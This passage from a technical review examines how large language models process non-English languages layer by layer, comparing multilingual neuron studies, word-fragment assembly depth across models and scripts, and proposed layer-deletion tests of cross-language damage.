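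The English candidate is harder to assign to a stage. If it is a real prediction, it belongs to prediction ensembling, and neurons that promote "flower" should be active in the middle layers when Llama-2 translates "fleur" into Chinese. If it is a by-product of a concept that lies close to English tokens, those neurons may be inactive. Researchers could identify the neurons from the model's weights, check whether they are active, and then switch them off. If this made "花" less probable, it would show that later layers depend on an English prediction. If it made only "flower" less probable, the English word would be a side effect.

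Martins and Dunn could identify a sentence's language at every layer of a small Llama model, including the last. This suggests that detokenization doesn't turn French and Chinese words into representations without a language. Residual sharpening should remove whatever the model no longer needs, but the result is compatible with that. In ordinary text the next word is usually in the same language as the previous ones, so the language is still useful at the end. Translation prompts would be a better test of sharpening, because the source language should fade from the last-token vector in the final layers while the target language remains.

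### Four stages from multilingual neurons

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, arrived at another set of four stages by counting neurons. They argue that earlier work blurred an important group, the neurons that respond to several languages but not all of them. Their score adds a term to the entropy that Tang and colleagues used:

score = −Σ qₖ · log qₖ − λ · max pₖ

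Here pₖ and qₖ are the neuron's activity in language k before and after dividing by the total, as in the earlier score. The new term favours neurons that are highly active in at least one language. In the earlier example, neurons A and D had the same entropy, 0.74, although D was almost never active. With λ set to 1, A scores 0.14 and D scores 0.73, so the method ranks A ahead of D.

The method keeps the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest scores and counts the languages in which each is highly active. A *language-specific* neuron is highly active in one language, a *language-related* neuron in several, and a *general* neuron in all ten languages studied.

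The main model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral that had learned to solve mathematics problems in several languages. The numbers of neurons at each depth suggested four stages to the researchers:

- **Multilingual understanding:** language-specific and language-related neurons are common in the initial layers, and general neurons are fewer.
- **Shared semantic space reasoning:** in the intermediate layers, the first two types almost disappear and general neurons dominate.
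- **Multilingual output space transformation:** language-specific and language-related neurons peak again, and general neurons fall to their lowest number.
- **Vocabulary space outputting:** general neurons reach their maximum in the last layer.

The last stage is the main departure from the usual three-part account, which has no place for a final rise in general neurons. A second mathematics model, built on Llama, showed the same overall pattern. Zhang and colleagues place the fourth stage in the last layer but describe the other boundaries only in words and graphs, so it is mainly the order that can be compared with the general scheme:

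| Boundary | Multilingual neurons | General scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Between stages 1 and 2 | Language neurons almost disappear | Attention becomes less local, and classifiers for word meaning improve |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | Language neurons return, and general ones decline | Prediction neurons appear, at about 0.50 |
| Between stages 3 and 4 | General neurons rise to their maximum, in the last layer | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, at about 0.90 |

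**Understanding and detokenization.** A neuron that helps join the fragments of French words would be active mainly on French text, so it would count as French-specific. The early peak in language-specific neurons, on which the first multilingual stage is based, may therefore reflect detokenization in several languages. But BLOOM's 7-billion-parameter version suggests that a model can detokenize without this peak. Tang and colleagues found hardly any language-specific neurons in the first half of its layers, while Busigin and Pinter found that the same model detokenizes English words in its early and middle layers. The comparison would be stronger with French or Arabic words, because English may need few dedicated neurons.

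The match between output transformation and prediction ensembling is more convincing. A neuron that promotes Chinese words should be active mostly on Chinese text. In an English-only experiment, its English counterpart would look like a prediction neuron. The depths are also close, since language-specific neurons become common from layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and from about layer 48 of 80 in Llama-2-70B. To check, researchers could multiply each language-specific neuron's output vector by U. If the late ones are prediction neurons, each should strongly promote a few tokens of its own language.

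**Vocabulary output and residual sharpening.** The evidence here is thin. Suppression neurons that remove unneeded features might be active in every language and so count as general, but nobody has shown that the suppression neurons and the general neurons are the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the final rise reflects the vocabulary that all languages share. Their choice of text could also contribute, because they measured activity on answers to mathematics problems. Digits and symbols look much the same in every language, so neurons that help write numbers would tend to count as general.

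They also say that general neurons are relatively few in the initial layers, but later say that the final maximum is consistent with the early layers. Both statements can be true only if "early" and "initial" refer to different layers.

The results for English make it less clear what "general" means. English had 46 language-specific and 603 language-related neurons, compared with averages of 613 and 2,006 for the other languages. Switching off the English neurons barely affected English answers. Zhang and colleagues think that neurons serving English are shared with almost every other language and so fall into the general group. If so, the counts are consistent with a middle stage that is language-neutral, but also with one that relies on machinery the model developed mainly for English.

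The researchers then trained the model to make its reasoning in other languages agree more closely with its English reasoning. When they used only Chinese and German, average accuracy across ten languages rose from 57.8 to 63.6 percent. Languages not used in the training gained an average of 205 language-related neurons each and lost 36 language-specific ones, almost the same as Chinese and German. This is consistent with the model relying more on shared processing after training. However, the neuron counts and accuracy changed together, and the researchers switched off neurons by type and language, not by stage, so the experiment does not show what any one stage contributes.

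### Do heavily split scripts need more early layers?

If early layers assemble words from tokens, this should take more layers in languages whose words are split into many tokens. According to Mehta and colleagues, Odia, an Indian language with its own script, needs about ten times as many tokens as English for texts with a similar number of characters. The model they examined officially supports Odia and Burmese, yet it splits both more severely than Māori and Amharic, which it does not support.

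Busigin and Pinter measured how depth grows with the number of fragments, though only for English words that they had split artificially. The table shows the first layer at which patching closed 80 percent of the gap:

| Model | Layers | Two fragments | Three | Four | Relative depth for four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.38 |
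| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 0.46 |
| BLOOM-7B | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 0.57 |

The range of 0.06 to 0.30 in the first table therefore does not cover longer words in every model. In Llama-2, a six-fragment word takes only one more layer to assemble than a three-fragment word. At that rate, a ten-fragment word would be complete by layer 7 or 8, before the output language takes effect at layer 12. In BLOOM, a four-fragment word is not complete until after the midpoint, so assembly could overlap with the stage that works on meaning. BLOOM's figure is somewhat less certain, because the relation between its rebuilt vectors and its predictions was noisier than in the other models.

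The position of the fragment that differs also matters, not just the number of fragments. Llama-2 took until layer 5 to distinguish three-fragment words that differed in their first fragment, but only until layer 3 when they differed only in the middle one, because the information had less distance to travel to the end of the word. If this holds in other languages, words that differ at the beginning and share long endings should take more layers than words that share long beginnings and differ at the end. Turkish would be a good test because it adds strings of suffixes to a stem.

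*Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) provides some evidence from a script that tokenizers split into many tokens. It tests whether models can match names in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi, with the same names in Latin letters. On average, a Devanagari name takes 16.5 tokens in the Qwen model, 10.1 in Llama and 9.3 in Gemma. The names are about 17 characters long, so many probably contain more than one word.

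The study gave Qwen each name by itself and checked at layer 8 whether the nearest of 601 Latin-script names was the right one. Longer names were matched correctly less often, as expected if long strings of fragments are harder to assemble. But for individual names, the difference in token count between the two scripts barely predicted the difference in performance (correlations of 0.02 with English prompts and 0.06 with Marathi ones). Names with a higher ratio of Devanagari to Latin tokens did gain slightly more from a switch to Latin script, with a correlation of 0.17 for the 489 names of foreign origin.

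Familiar spelling seems to matter more than the number of tokens in a name. Automatically converting the names to Latin letters split them into fewer tokens, but it did not reliably improve performance and made it worse in most conditions. The Latin spellings that people use did help, perhaps because the model has learned to link those particular tokens to the name.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* similarly suggests that models do not assemble words the same way in every script. Further training improved early word assembly in Arabic and German, but the early layers appeared more fragmented in Chinese. The paper proposes that this is because the model memorizes more and relies less on rules in Chinese.

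None of these results shows how many layers a model needs to assemble a word in a heavily split script. Researchers could test this directly with Chinese characters. Llama-2 has a single token for "花" but can also process the character as three bytes, so they could compare the two vectors layer by layer, as Busigin and Pinter did for English. For words without a single token, they could use the method of Mehta and colleagues, who copy the vector at a fragment into a prompt where the model is told to repeat a word. Assembly would be complete at the earliest layer whose vector lets the model write out the whole word. Comparing Odia and English words split into the same number of fragments would then separate the effect of splitting from the effect of unfamiliarity.

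### Would losing a layer harm every language equally?

Deleting or swapping layers would test the whole layout at once, but Lad and colleagues did this on mostly English text. A limited search found no study that deletes or swaps whole layers of a decoder and compares the damage across languages.

The closest result comes from *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT* (2021), which removed attention heads from mBERT and tested whether the model could still judge if one sentence follows from another. For all languages tested, the bottom layers mattered more than the top ones for transfer between languages. For most languages, removing heads from the middle layers did less harm, unlike in BERT, mBERT's English counterpart. Performance fell less for languages with a lot of training data and for those with English-like word order. Among languages with other word orders, it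 fell most for Turkish.

This result supports the idea that other languages depend heavily on early layers. The study cannot test the late layers, because its task does not require mBERT to write a word in any language. It also left the feed-forward layers in place, although in Llama-2 they do half of the work of joining fragments.

Zhao and colleagues switched off language-specific neurons in Mistral, a decoder model, and tested its reading comprehension. Switching off those in the first six layers harmed performance much more in other languages than in English, while switching off those in the last three layers did little harm in any language. The early-layer result is consistent with the model having to do more work to assemble words in other languages. The late-layer result gives little sign that those languages need an extra conversion step, but short answers may not require much conversion,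 and the researchers disabled only selected neurons, not whole layers.

*Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models for Multilingual Inference* (2024) removes weights throughout a model and finds that features with large values on translation examples are important for translation into English. This finding does not establish what role each layer plays.

A direct test would run the same sentences in several languages through a model, delete one layer at a time, and calculate

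excess damage = (loss of accuracy in the other language) − (loss of accuracy in English)

If the general stages fully explain how the model processes other languages, the excess should be near zero at every depth. If other languages need more work to assemble tokens into words, the excess should be positive in the early layers, and larger for scripts that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. If the model converts an English-leaning state into the target language, the excess should be positive again near the end.

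A late excess would still have two explanations. In the earlier example, each of eight layers added 1 to the right word's score, so the word still beat a competitor's 5 after one layer was removed. Suppose the right Chinese word gets 1.5 from each of only four layers. It beats the same competitor by 6 to 5 with all four layers, but loses by 4.5 to 5 when one is removed. Removing a layer would then hurt predictions in Chinese more only because fewer layers contribute to each word.

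The model's wrong answers would help to tell these explanations apart. If deleting a late layer makes the model write "flower" instead of "花", the deletion has probably removed part of a conversion from English into Chinese. If the model writes other Chinese words, it has more likely lost some of its support for the right one. Researchers would also need to compare words that the intact model predicts with equal confidence in both languages, since a weak prediction is easier to overturn whichever layer is deleted.
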